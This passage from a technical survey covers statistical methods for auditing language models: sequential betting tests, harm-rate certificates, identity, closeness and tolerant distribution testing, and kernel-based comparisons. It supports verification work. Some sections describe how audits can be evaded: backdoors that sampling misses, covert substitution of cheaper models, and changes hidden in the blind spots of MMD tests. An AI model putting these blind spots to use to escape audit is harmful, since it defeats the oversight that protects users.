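The tolerance is hard to set because it is measured by what a neural network can distinguish. For some altered models, the estimated distance kept rising as the network received more data, so a model that appears to be within the tolerance may be outside it. In two settings where one model seemed to be within the tolerance, the test raised an alarm in three of 24 runs. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise at least three alarms in 24 runs about 12% of the time, so the result could be due to chance or to a poor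 estimate of the distance. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only after a particular trigger. More samples will not reveal a backdoor if the prompts never include its trigger.

### Choosing what to check next

Betting also lets the auditor choose each prompt based on earlier results. Zhou, Xie and Liu use this to decide whether an update has made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither, within a set tolerance. An automated judge predicts the outcome for every prompt, and people label the prompts that the method selects. On MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, choosing prompts at random and ignoring the judge took 5.4 times as many labels as their method on average. Choosing at random but using the judge's predictions took 1.36 times as many. None of the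 9,600 runs, across their method and the competing ones, reached a wrong decision.

A standard way of choosing prompts took 9.5 times as many labels. It minimizes the variance of the estimate, so it rarely checks prompts on which the judge is confident. But a rarely checked prompt has a large weight when it is chosen, and the auditor could lose the whole stake if its label is unexpected. The auditor therefore has to keep every bet small, even if no unexpected label appears. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had the same problem when they used older models' results to choose questions for a new one. Choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than their more elaborate rules.

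In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let the auditor search for a group of inputs on which a system performs badly. The audit tests whether accuracy meets a target in every group above a certain size, so the auditor can bet against whichever group looks weakest. They tried this on a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category. With a target of 83%, an auditor who already knew which category to check would need only about 20 observations, far fewer than 332, because failures in that category are common.

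Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues test a second hypothesis, that the auditor's search will find a weak group within a set budget. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject this hypothesis before the budget is spent. Even then, rejecting it shows only that this particular search failed to find a weak group. In their experiments, audits with weak search strategies often passed systems that had real faults.

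Stopping early also saves effort when comparing many models. In *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), identifying the top three of 395 models on a benchmark took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models clearly scored too low to qualify. When only the twenty highest-scoring models were compared, it took 31%.

### Testing many kinds of harm

The correction for testing several harm categories depends on the claim. An auditor who tests 16 categories and approves the model only if all of them pass needs no correction, and 332 clean responses per category are enough. If the model has a harm rate of 1% or more in some category, that category has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the model has at most a 5% chance of being approved.

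If the auditor issues a separate certificate for each of the 16 categories, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error probability by 16, which raises the required stake from 20 to 16/0.05 = 320. Each category then needs 638 clean responses, compared with 574 for a fixed-size test with the same correction. Doubling the number of categories adds about 77 responses to each, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of categories.

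Some methods reuse the error allowance as the audit proceeds. Under Holm's method, once one category has reached 320, the next has to reach only 15/0.05 = 300, and the last only 20. *AnyRank* (2026) applies a more general form of this idea to ranking robot control systems.

A looser standard limits the expected share of false certificates among those issued. The e-Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Patra and Jha describe, issues j certificates if the j largest stakes are all at least 16/(0.05j). One certificate still requires a stake of 320, but eight require stakes of only 40 each (408 clean responses per category), and all 16 require 20 each. The looser standard may suit a broad survey of minor harms, but for catastrophic ones a regulator would probably want to limit the chance of even one false certificate.

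An auditor who monitors a deployed model has the opposite aim, to raise an alarm if any category goes wrong. In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) compare ways of combining the stakes from separate bets, one per category, that the category has gone wrong. The average is never slower than Bonferroni, because if one of 16 stakes reaches 320, the average is at least 20. The product is faster when many categories have gone wrong. If the categories are independent, 16 stakes of only 1.21 each are enough for a product of 20. But when only one category has a problem, losses in the others can cancel its gains.

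Bharti and colleagues recommend putting half the money on the average and half on the product. They simulated 250 streams of data. When 1% of the streams had a problem, the product failed to detect it within 1,000 rounds, while the combined bet was about as fast as Bonferroni. When 75% had a problem, the combined bet usually raised the alarm within 50 rounds, well before Bonferroni. Each round takes one observation from every stream, so 50 rounds use 12,500 observations. The alarm shows that at least one category has a problem, but the auditor still has to find out which ones do.

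## How many samples does it take to tell whether two distributions are the same?

An auditor who suspects that a company is serving a different model from the one it advertises has to compare whole output distributions instead of a single harm rate. The betting test of Richter and colleagues does this with a neural network, so it can detect only differences that the network can learn. Distribution testing has the harder goal of detecting any difference of at least ε in total variation distance. The simplest case is uniformity testing, where the reference distribution gives all k outcomes the same probability.

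### Counting coincidences

Suppose there are a million outcomes and ε is 0.1. An auditor who draws 100,000 samples will see fewer than one in ten of the outcomes, most of those only once, so comparing each outcome's frequency with one in a million is pointless. The auditor can instead compare the samples with each other. A group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Similarly, 100,000 samples form about 5 billion pairs, and in some of those pairs both samples will be the same outcome.

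Two independent samples coincide with probability Σ p(i)², which is called the collision probability. For the uniform distribution it is k × (1/k)² = 1/k. For any other distribution, expanding the square gives

Σ (p(i) − 1/k)² = Σ p(i)² − 1/k,

so the collision probability exceeds 1/k by the sum of the squared deviations from uniform. If p is at least ε away from uniform, the absolute deviations add up to at least 2ε. Their squares add up to the least when all the deviations are the same size, 2ε/k, and the sum is then k × (2ε/k)² = 4ε²/k. The collision probability of a distribution that is ε-far from uniform is therefore at least (1 + 4ε²)/k.

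The collision test counts the coinciding pairs and rejects if there are too many. In the example, the auditor expects 5,000 coincidences if the distribution is uniform and at least 5,200 if it is 0.1 away from uniform. The count has a standard deviation of about 71. With the threshold halfway, at 5,100, the test wrongly rejects the uniform distribution about 8% of the time. It wrongly accepts about as often when the distribution is exactly 0.1 from uniform because half of the outcomes have a probability of 1.2 in a million each and the other half 0.8 in a million each.

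The same comparison gives the general rate. With n samples there are about n²/2 pairs, so the gap between the two expected counts is 2ε²n²/k, and the standard deviation is about n/√(2k). Dividing one by the other gives

gap / standard deviation = 2√2 × ε²n/√k.

For the gap to stand out, n has to be some constant multiple of √k/ε². In the example, √k/ε² is 100,000.

This calculation ignores the fact that the pairs overlap. If one outcome is unusually likely, many samples land on it and produce many coincidences at once. When Goldreich and Ron introduced the test in 2000, they used a loose bound on this effect and required √k/ε⁴ samples, which is 10 million in the example. In *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016) bounded the variation in the number of coincidences more carefully and proved that √k/ε² samples are enough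 for the same test, up to a constant factor.

The constants in such proofs can still be large. Canonne proves that 64√k/ε² samples, or 6.4 million here, are enough to keep the error rate at or below 1/3. This upper bound comes from inequalities that hold for every possible distribution, and the 8% error rate above suggests that far fewer samples are needed.

### Why no other test does much better

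In 2008 Liam Paninski proved that every uniformity test needs on the order of √k/ε² samples. His proof constructs distributions that are far from uniform but hard to recognize as such. The outcomes are arranged in pairs, and a coin toss for each pair decides which outcome gets probability (1 + 2ε)/k and which gets (1 − 2ε)/k. Every distribution built this way is exactly ε away from uniform.

An auditor who doesn't know how the coins fell learns nothing from an outcome that appears once. It was equally likely to have been raised or lowered, so its average probability is 1/k, the same as under the uniform distribution. Only a pair that receives at least two samples is informative. If the distribution is uniform, two samples from the same pair are the same outcome half of the time. If it is one of the altered distributions, they are the same with probability

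(½ + ε)² + (½ − ε)² = ½ + 2ε².

Each such double hit is like one toss of a coin that is either fair or biased by 2ε², and it takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ tosses to tell which. Since n samples produce about n²/k double hits, the auditor needs n²/k to be at least about 1/ε⁴, which means that n must be at least about √k/ε². (The full proof also covers pairs that receive three or more samples.)

With a million outcomes and ε at 0.1, 10,000 samples give about 100 double hits, and the auditor has to distinguish an average of 50 matches from an average of 52. With 100,000 samples, there are about 10,000 double hits, and the averages are 5,000 and 5,200, with a standard deviation of 50.

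### From uniform to any known reference

Auditors can use uniformity tests even though few of the reference distributions they care about are uniform. Oded Goldreich showed in 2016 that an auditor who knows the reference distribution can turn any identity test into a uniformity test by relabelling the samples.

The main idea is to split likely outcomes into copies. Suppose the reference model refuses a request with probability ½, answers it partly with probability ¼ and complies with probability ¼. Whenever the auditor sees a refusal, they toss a coin to relabel it as "refusal A" or "refusal B". For the reference model, all four labels now have probability ¼. If the audited model's original probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, its four labels have probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The split makes the reference distribution uniform and leaves the audited model's distance from it unchanged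 at 0.1.

This works only if every reference probability is a whole multiple of the same small unit. Two earlier steps, which Canonne sets out in detail, make sure of that:

1. With probability ½, the auditor replaces each sample with an outcome chosen uniformly at random. Every outcome then has a reference probability of at least 1/(2k), and all distances are halved.
2. The auditor rounds each reference probability down to a multiple of 1/(4k). To match the rounding, the auditor relabels a small fraction of each outcome's samples as a new, extra outcome. This at most halves the distances again.
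3. The auditor splits an outcome with a reference probability of m/(4k) into m copies, which gives 4k equally likely labels in all.

The labels are uniform if the audited distribution equals the reference, and at least ε/4 from uniform if it is ε away. To relabel the samples, the auditor needs to know the reference but not the audited distribution. Replacing k with 4k and ε with ε/4 in √k/ε² multiplies the number of samples by 32, and a better choice of parameters lowers this to about 12. Identity testing therefore has the same rate as uniformity testing, √k/ε², and the uniform distribution is the hardest reference to test against, up to a constant factor.

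### References that are easier to test

Many references are much easier than the worst case. Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant worked out how the cost of identity testing depends on the reference q itself. Leaving aside its most likely outcome and its rarest ones, the number of samples is roughly

(Σ q(i)^(2/3))^(3/2) / ε².

For the uniform distribution, the formula again gives √k/ε². But if the first outcome has probability ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛ and so on, the sum stays small however many outcomes there are, and the formula gives at most about 110 samples when ε is 0.1.

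A simpler calculation shows why rare outcomes add little to the number of samples needed. Suppose a reference spreads 99% of its probability evenly over 1,000 outcomes and the last 1% over a million others. The auditor can merge the million rare outcomes into one, which reduces the distance from any other distribution by at most 0.01. Testing the remaining 1,001 outcomes with ε lowered from 0.1 to 0.09 takes about 3,900 samples, ignoring constants, compared with about 100,000 for a uniform reference over all 1,001,000 outcomes.

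An auditor who knows the reference can do such a calculation before drawing any samples. Needing fewer samples doesn't weaken the guarantee, since the test still has to detect every distribution that is ε away from this particular reference.

### When both distributions are unknown

In closeness testing the auditor has only samples from both distributions. Batu and colleagues compared two kinds of coincidence, those within each sample and those between the two samples. If the distributions are p and q, then

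Σ p(i)² + Σ q(i)² − 2 Σ p(i)q(i) = Σ (p(i) − q(i))².

The first two terms are the collision probabilities for p and for q, and Σ p(i)q(i) is the probability that a draw from p matches a draw from q. The left side is zero when the distributions are the same and positive when they differ, so if they differ, two draws from the same distribution match more often, on average, than a draw from p matches a draw from q.

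Chan, Valiant and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, found the exact order of growth. The number of samples needed from each distribution is

max(k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √k/ε²).

With a million outcomes and ε = 0.1, the first term is about 215,000 and the second is 100,000. The first term is larger whenever ε is above 1/k^(1/4), which is about 0.03 here.

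The proof that the extra samples are necessary uses a pair of distributions that share their common outcomes and differ only in their rare ones. In the example, both distributions would have the same 194,000 or so common outcomes, each with a probability of 4.6 in a million. Each distribution would spread the remaining 10% of its probability over 250,000 rare outcomes, each with a probability of 0.4 in a million. The two distributions have no rare outcomes in common, so the distance between them is 0.1.

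An auditor who draws 100,000 samples from each distribution will find about 41,800 matches between the two samples, all on common outcomes. If the distributions were identical, there would be about 400 more, from the rare outcomes. An auditor who knew the reference distribution could look only at the rare outcomes, but one who doesn't know it can't tell a match on a rare outcome from a match on a common one. That auditor has to estimate the expected number of matches from the repeats within each sample, and this comparison has a random error of about 290. With 215,000 samples from each distribution, the shortfall is about three times the random error. At that size, each common outcome appears about once in each sample on average, so the auditor is starting to recognize which outcomes are common.

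The test that Chan and colleagues propose goes through the outcomes one at a time. If outcome i appears Xᵢ times in one sample and Yᵢ times in the other, the test adds up

[(Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² − Xᵢ − Yᵢ] / (Xᵢ + Yᵢ)

over all the outcomes that appeared, and reports a difference if the total is large. An outcome seen four times adds 3 if all four appearances were in one sample, 0 if they split three to one, and −1 if they split evenly. These values average to zero when the outcome is equally likely under both distributions. Dividing by the number of appearances keeps the common outcomes from drowning out the rare ones.

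*A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions (2016)* reaches the same rate by adapting the idea of splitting outcomes into copies, and its method shows where the exponent of 2/3 comes from. Since the auditor doesn't know the reference probabilities, the method first draws m samples from one of the distributions and gives each outcome one extra copy for every time it appears. Likely outcomes get many copies, which lowers the collision probability to about 1/m. Testing the relabelled distributions then takes on the order of k/(√m × ε²) further samples. A larger m therefore means more samples in the first stage and fewer in the second. The two stages use about the same number when m is k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3).

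The auditor doesn't have to draw the same number of samples from each model. Someone who runs a copy of the reference model can often sample it cheaply but has to pay the company for each response from the audited model. With a million samples from the reference, the auditor in the example needs only about 100,000 from the audited model, the same number as if the reference distribution were known exactly. More reference samples would not reduce that number further.

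### Lowering the chance of a wrong verdict

These rates are for a fixed error probability, such as 1/3. For smaller values of δ, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*, proved that closeness testing takes on the order of

k^(2/3) log(1/δ)^(1/3)/ε^(4/3) + (√(k log(1/δ)) + log(1/δ))/ε²

samples. Going from an error probability of 1% to one in a million triples the cost of majority voting. The best identity test then needs only about 1.7 times as many samples when k is large, and the first term for closeness testing grows by a factor of 1.4.

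The number of samples has to grow as δ shrinks, because some samples contain no repeats, and the auditor can't use those to tell the uniform distribution from one that is uniform over a random half of the outcomes. The second distribution is at distance ½ from uniform. The probability that n samples from it contain no repeats is about e^(−n²/k), and it is even higher for the uniform distribution. Whatever verdict the test gives on such a sample will be wrong for one of the two distributions. To keep both error probabilities below δ, the auditor needs on the order of √(k log(1/δ)) samples, so that a sample without repeats is rare enough.

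The collision test does not reach the best rate when δ is very small. If ten samples happen to land on one outcome, they add 45 matching pairs to the count, which can be enough to cause a false alarm. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed in a 2019 paper on identity testing that a cruder-looking statistic does reach the best rate. The auditor treats the observed frequencies as the true distribution and computes their distance from uniform.

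Researchers had assumed that this test could not work with fewer than k samples, because most outcomes never appear and the computed distance is close to 1 whether or not the distributions are the same. With 100,000 samples from a million possible outcomes, the computed distance is about 0.9048 for the uniform distribution and 0.9050 for the two-level distribution at distance 0.1. But that gap corresponds to about 181 more outcomes that never appear, and the number of missing outcomes has a standard deviation of only about 65. Changing one sample changes that number by at most one, so the result changes little if a few extra samples happen to land on the same outcome.

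The 2020 closeness test uses the same principle. It draws two batches of samples from each distribution. For each outcome, it takes the differences in counts between batches from different distributions and subtracts the differences between batches from the same distribution. If the distributions are identical, all four batches are interchangeable, so the result averages zero.

### Samples from many prompts

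All of this assumes that every sample comes from the same distribution. An auditor who works through a fixed list of prompts draws each response from a different distribution. Collecting one response to each of many prompts is the best way to estimate a harm rate with a given number of samples, but it can be useless for identity testing.

Suppose the reference model has two equally likely answers to each prompt, and no two prompts share an answer. The audited model has the same two answers available but always picks the same one for a given prompt. With one response per prompt, the auditor sees a list of different answers from either model and can't tell the models apart. With two responses per prompt, the reference model repeats its answer half the time, and the audited model repeats its answer every time.

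*Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (Garg, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses this construction to study tests of the average distribution over many sources, such as prompts. With one sample from each source, no test works in general unless the number of samples is at least proportional to k. With two from each, on the order of √k/ε² + 1/ε⁴ samples are enough, which is about 110,000 in the example with a million outcomes. The auditor also has to record which samples came from the same source, because Garg and colleagues prove that a test that pools all the samples can fail even when their number is proportional to k. For closeness testing, they prove that three samples per source restore the k^(2/3) rate, with a worse dependence on ε, and they expect two to be enough.

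### What the rates mean for text

With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about 2.5 × 10^255 possible 50-token answers. The square root of that number is more than 10^127, and setting ε to 0.1 multiplies it by 100.

| Task | Order of growth | A million outcomes, ε = 0.1 | 50-token answers, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity testing | √k/ε² | 100,000 | 5 × 10^129 |
| Closeness testing | max(k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √k/ε²) | 215,000 from each | 4 × 10^171 from each |
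| Learning | k/ε² | 100 million | 3 × 10^257 |

These numbers mean that for any test that uses only a feasible number of sampled answers, there are two output distributions at distance ε that it can't reliably tell apart.

No useful model is the worst case, which would spread its probability evenly over every string of tokens, including gibberish. But even a little freedom at every position multiplies the number of possible answers. If a model had two equally likely choices for each of 50 tokens, it would have about 10^15 possible answers, and identity testing with ε = 0.1 would take about 3.4 billion samples, or 39 days at 1,000 responses a second. If only ten of the 50 positions offered a choice, there would be 1,024 possible answers, and about 3,200 samples would be enough.

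A smaller test of the first model would miss the following change. Suppose the company alters only the last token, so that the model picks one of the two words 60% of the time, and an unpredictable rule based on the first 49 tokens decides which word that is. The distance from the original is 0.1. Each word still appears half of the time across all answers, so the auditor has to find answers that share their first 49 tokens to detect the change. This is Paninski's construction applied to text. A company could make such a change deliberately, though it is unlikely to happen by accident.

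Most real differences will be easier to find than the worst case behind the lower bound, which still allows at least three ways to use fewer samples. One is to assume some structure. A continuous quantity has infinitely many possible values, and without assumptions no number of samples is enough. But if the slope of the unknown density on the interval from 0 to 1 is limited, Canonne reports that comparing it with a known density takes on the order of 1/ε^(5/2) samples, or about 316 when ε is 0.1. The guarantee holds only if the density really is that smooth, and an auditor of text would need to justify a comparable assumption about the model.

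The auditor can also run a coarser test by sorting answers into 100 types and comparing how often each type occurs. This reduces k to 100, so about 1,000 samples are enough for ε at 0.1. If the types occur at different rates, the full distributions must differ too, but passing the test shows only that the rates are similar. Sorting by subject, for instance, would probably miss the altered last word. Kernel tests, which some audits of language models use, have a similar limitation because they are most sensitive to differences that the chosen measure of similarity picks up.

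Stronger access can help even more. In a 2020 survey, Canonne describes tests that can look up the probability of an outcome or draw samples restricted to a chosen set of outcomes. An auditor who could fix the first 49 tokens and redraw the last one would notice the 60/40 split after a few hundred draws.

Whatever kind of access the tester has, a test for identical distributions may reject a model over a difference too small to matter. With a million outcomes and ε = 0.1, the standard guarantee that the collision test will accept a distribution holds only if the distribution is within about 0.00005 of uniform. A test that reliably accepts larger harmless differences needs many more samples.

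## Why does testing for "close enough" cost more than testing for "identical"?

Two deployments that run the same model correctly rarely have exactly the same output distribution. Computers round the result of each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the type of chip and the number of other requests on the server. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to check that a provider is running a model correctly, cites an experiment in which a model that always took its most probable token gave 80 different responses in 1,000 runs on one prompt.

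Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four open models on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size (how many prompts the server processes together). In one example, two runs produced the same text until they reached a token where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave each about 46.65%. The total variation distance between the runs at that token is about 0.03. An auditor who sampled the token 2,800 times could tell the runs apart with a 5% chance of error each way. A test for identical distributions would then reject an honest provider, and more samples would make the rejection more certain.

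Providers also add their own instructions and change the sampling settings. When *KBF* (2026) varied these in six ways, four existing audit methods raised false alarms on services running the right model.

### Two distances instead of one

A tolerant tester must accept any distribution within distance ε₁ of the target and reject any distribution at least a larger distance ε₂ away, each with probability at least 1 − δ. Either verdict is valid for distributions in between. Setting ε₁ to zero gives the ordinary test for whether a distribution is identical to the target.

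The collision test is badly suited to this task. Suppose the target is uniform over a million outcomes, and a deployment matches it except that one outcome has an extra 0.1% of the probability. The distance between them is only 0.001, but the chance that two samples coincide doubles, from one in a million to two in a million. A distribution at distance 0.1, with the difference spread evenly over all the outcomes, raises that chance by only 4%. The smaller departure therefore increases the chance of a collision 25 times as much as the larger one.

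*The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reduces this problem. Its tester, like that of Chan and colleagues, compares two sets of counts outcome by outcome and divides each squared difference by a scaling factor. It estimates the factor from a separate batch of samples. Once the samples outnumber the outcomes, the factor also grows with the difference between the counts, so a single mismatched outcome adds to the total roughly in proportion to the mismatch rather than its square. The tester doesn't need to know ε₁, and it becomes more tolerant as the number of samples grows.

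### What tolerance costs

No test can avoid the cost entirely. Canonne and colleagues prove that tolerant uniformity testing takes at least on the order of

√k/ε₂² + (k/log k) × [ε₁/ε₂² + (ε₁/ε₂²)²]

samples. The first term is the cost without tolerance. The second grows almost in proportion to k. The table applies the formula to a million outcomes with ε₂ = 0.1, using natural logarithms and ignoring constant factors.

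| Tolerance ε₁ | Samples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 108,000 |
| 0.01 | 245,000 |
| 0.03 | 969,000 |
| 0.05 | 2.3 million |

A tolerance of 0.001 requires almost no extra samples, and it is ten times the tolerance that earlier analyses had guaranteed for the same number of samples. The number of extra samples then grows in proportion to ε₁ until ε₁ reaches ε₂² (0.01 here), and with the square of ε₁ after that. Accepting everything within 0.05 takes about 23 times as many samples as accepting only the uniform distribution. If the auditor knows both distributions only through samples, the test needs 215,000 samples without tolerance, and the figure in the last row becomes 2.4 million.

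These figures are lower bounds. Canonne and colleagues' tester may need up to log k times as many samples for the second term, a factor of about 14 here. When ε₁ is a fixed fraction of ε₂, as in the last row, earlier tests match the lower bound up to a constant factor.

The increase from √k to nearly k is about the largest possible for properties that stay the same when the outcomes are relabeled. Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2021) prove in *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* that, for every such property, tolerance at most squares the number of samples needed, ignoring logarithmic factors.

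### Different distances, same coincidences

Two distributions can be at different distances from uniform and still produce almost the same coincidences. Here is a pair over a million outcomes:

- Distribution A is the earlier two-level example at distance 0.1, with probabilities of 1.2 and 0.8 in a million.
- Distribution B gives three quarters of the outcomes exactly one in a million, an eighth of them 1.4 in a million and an eighth 0.6 in a million. Its distance from uniform is 0.05.

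With ε₁ = 0.05 and ε₂ = 0.1, a tolerant tester must reject A and accept B. As in Paninski's construction, the auditor doesn't know which outcomes have the higher probabilities. The chance that two samples coincide is 1.04 in a million for both distributions, and the chance that three coincide is also equal. In 100,000 samples, the auditor should expect about 5,200 matching pairs and 187 matching triples from either distribution. The distributions first differ in groups of four matching samples, with 5.17 expected for A and 5.19 for B. By a rough calculation, the auditor needs about two million samples to tell A from B reliably using groups of four.

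Other pairs are even harder to tell apart. To prove their lower bound, Canonne and colleagues draw the probability of each outcome at random from one of two sources. Both sources have the same average, average square, average cube and so on, up to a power proportional to log k, but the average distance from 1/k is larger for one than for the other. With too few samples, the number of times any one outcome appears has almost the same distribution under both sources. The difference is at most 1/(20k), so even all k outcomes together provide very little evidence about which source was used.

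Such pairs exist because total variation adds up the absolute values |p(i) − 1/k|, and the graph of an absolute value has a sharp corner at zero. Coincidences among two, three or four samples give estimates of the sums of squares, cubes and fourth powers of the probabilities. Combining these estimates gives a polynomial of low degree, which is too smooth to follow the corner closely. An ordinary tester doesn't have this problem because it only has to detect that the sum of squares is above its minimum. A tolerant tester also has to determine how the excess is divided between many small deviations and a few large ones.

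*Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) finds the same pattern in several other statistical problems. A small tolerance makes the test no harder, but larger ones make it progressively harder, until it is as hard as estimating the distance itself.

### Sorting responses into a few categories

An auditor can avoid most of the extra samples by sorting the responses into a few categories, such as refusal, partial help and full help. With so few categories, the auditor can learn the whole distribution and calculate its distance from the reference.

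Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, gives a short proof with explicit constants. Total variation is the largest difference in probability over all sets of categories, and k categories form 2^k sets. For any one set, the observed share exceeds the true share by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²). Adding this up over all the sets and requiring the total to be at most δ gives

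n ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²).

Suppose an auditor uses ten categories, knows the reference distribution, and chooses ε₁ = 0.05, ε₂ = 0.1 and δ = 5%. The auditor needs to learn the audited distribution to within half the gap between ε₁ and ε₂, or 0.025, which takes 7,942 samples. The model passes if the observed distance from the reference is at most 0.075. If the observed distance is 0.06, the true distance is between 0.035 and 0.085 with 95% confidence.

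With no tolerance, the same method takes 1,986 samples. A tolerance of 0.05 multiplies that number by four, compared with a factor of 23 when there are a million outcomes, while a tolerance of 0.01 increases it by less than a quarter. The number of samples depends on the gap between the two distances, and *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) gives the general rate as (k + log(1/δ))/(ε₂ − ε₁)². If the reference is another model that the auditor can only sample, then by the same argument the auditor needs twice as many samples, or 15,884 from each model at a tolerance of 0.05.

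The choice of proof makes a large difference to the bill. Priami (2026), in *GenOS*, a framework for deciding when one part of an AI coding system can replace another, gives a similar certificate for comparing two sampled distributions over k categories. To keep the error in the distance below τ for a single comparison, it requires

n ≥ (k²/(2τ²)) × ln(4k/δ).

With ten categories, τ = 0.025 and δ = 5%, this is about 535,000 samples from each distribution, 34 times as many as the argument over sets requires. Priami's proof limits the error in each category to τ/k and allows for all k errors being that large at once, so the number of samples grows with k² instead of k. The certificate is valid, but an auditor who relied on this proof would collect far more samples than necessary.

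An auditor can sometimes do without sorting. Chakraborty and colleagues show that if nearly all of the probability is on s outcomes, an auditor can learn the distribution from a number of samples proportional to s, even without knowing s or which outcomes they are. This would apply to a model that nearly always answers a prompt with one of a few hundred short strings.

Grouping outputs into categories hides differences within a category, such as the altered last word in the earlier example. Priami gives another example with six small sorting programs. A program that sorts a copy of its input and one that overwrites the input are equivalent if the auditor looks only at the list they return, but they fall into different categories if the auditor also records what happened to the input.

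### Choosing the two distances

The lower distance, ε₁, should cover the differences between deployments that the auditor considers honest. Kania and colleagues describe a similar problem in particle physics. Physicists get their predictions from imperfect simulators, so they estimate how wrong the predictions might be and treat only larger departures as evidence of new physics. An auditor can do the same by running the reference model on several kinds of hardware and with each permitted setting, then measuring how far apart the results are.

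Those measurements also need large samples. If a model's responses are spread evenly over ten categories, two samples of 1,000 responses each will appear to be about 0.05 apart on average, just by chance. An auditor who set ε₁ to that figure would be basing the tolerance on sampling noise. With 16,000 responses in each sample, the average falls to about 0.013.

*API-TAIL* (2026) sets its alarm threshold from responses that the auditor generates under many legitimate configurations, without first specifying a distance. On each of 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When 10% of the responses came from a different model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

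A large ε₁ also protects dishonest providers. If a provider secretly sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model, its output distribution is at most 0.05 from the honest one, however bad the cheaper model is. A tester with ε₁ = 0.05 must accept it. An auditor who wants any guarantee of detecting a 10% substitution needs an ε₂ of at most 0.1, and lower if the two models often give the same answers.

The upper distance, ε₂, depends on how large a change would do harm. A model that passes with ε₂ = 0.1 could still give full help with dangerous requests almost ten percentage points more often than the reference. For a category this serious, the auditor should set a separate limit on the harm rate rather than rely on the overall distance.

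The auditor also has to choose ε₂ for the categories in use, because merging categories can shrink a difference. In an example Priami constructed, a small change to a prompt alters the intended task 5% of the time. The resulting distance between distributions is 0.05 for tasks, 0.0275 for program behavior, and 0.005 for a checker's verdicts. A test with ε₂ chosen for the tasks would miss the change in the verdicts.

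If honest deployments differ by up to 0.05 and a change of 0.07 would matter, the ten-category test takes about 49,600 samples. If a change of 0.04 would matter, no number of samples is enough, because the test would have to accept and reject the same distributions. The auditor then has to narrow the range of honest deployments, for example by requiring the provider to declare its hardware. Karvonen and colleagues found that this can help. Their method compares a provider's tokens with those that a trusted copy of the model picks using the same random numbers. On one model, they had trouble detecting a rise in the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when they allowed for two types of chip, but the change was much easier to detect when the provider and the auditor used the same type.

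## How do audits compare language models using few samples?

With a few hundred responses, an auditor can test whether some feature of the answers has the same distribution for two models, but not whether the models have the same distribution over whole answers. A feature is anything the auditor can compute from a response, such as its length, its first word or whether it is a refusal. If the feature's distribution differs between the models, then the models differ, but if it is the same, they may still differ in other ways.

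A useful feature has so few possible values that a small sample can describe its distribution, but it still changes when a provider compresses, retrains or replaces a model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), for example, identifies models by their single-token answers. When asked for a "random" number, models return some numbers more often than others, and the most common numbers differ from model to model.

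### Comparing answers token by token

Gao and colleagues compare longer answers using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The auditor first chooses a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two responses to the same prompt are. If y and y′ are responses from the reference model, and z and z′ are responses from the audited model, then

MMD = average k(y, y′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(y, z).

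This is zero if the models are the same and positive if responses from the same model resemble each other more, on average, than responses from different models do.

With a kernel that scores identical responses 1 and all others 0, the MMD becomes the comparison of coincidences that Batu and colleagues used. But two 50-token responses are rarely identical, so a small sample may contain no coincidences. Gao and colleagues instead use a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two responses have the same token. Suppose two responses from the reference model match at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two from the audited model, but a reference response matches an audited one at only 11. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 11) = 2. With this kernel, every pair of responses to the same prompt provides some information, even if no two responses are identical.

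The price is a blind spot. With the Hamming kernel, the formula reduces to

MMD = Σ [P(token v at position i) − Q(token v at position i)]²,

where P and Q are the two models' probabilities and the sum runs over all positions and tokens. The test therefore depends only on how often each token appears at each position, and ignores how the tokens combine. Suppose one model answers "yes, yes" or "no, no" with equal probability, and another chooses each word by a separate coin toss. Their MMD is zero. The altered last word in the earlier example, which depends on the 49 tokens before it, would also go undetected however many responses the auditor drew.

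An auditor can use a permutation test to judge whether an observed MMD is larger than chance would produce. The auditor pools the responses, then repeatedly shuffles the labels that record which model each one came from and recomputes the MMD. If the models are the same, the labels are arbitrary, so the real value should look like the shuffled ones. If 12 of 999 shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1.3%. The test works at any sample size and needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions. Gao and colleagues could easily sample the reference model, so in their main experiments they drew both samples from it 1,000 times to see how much the MMD varies when a model is compared with itself. Shuffling gave similar results.

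### How much the Hamming test detects

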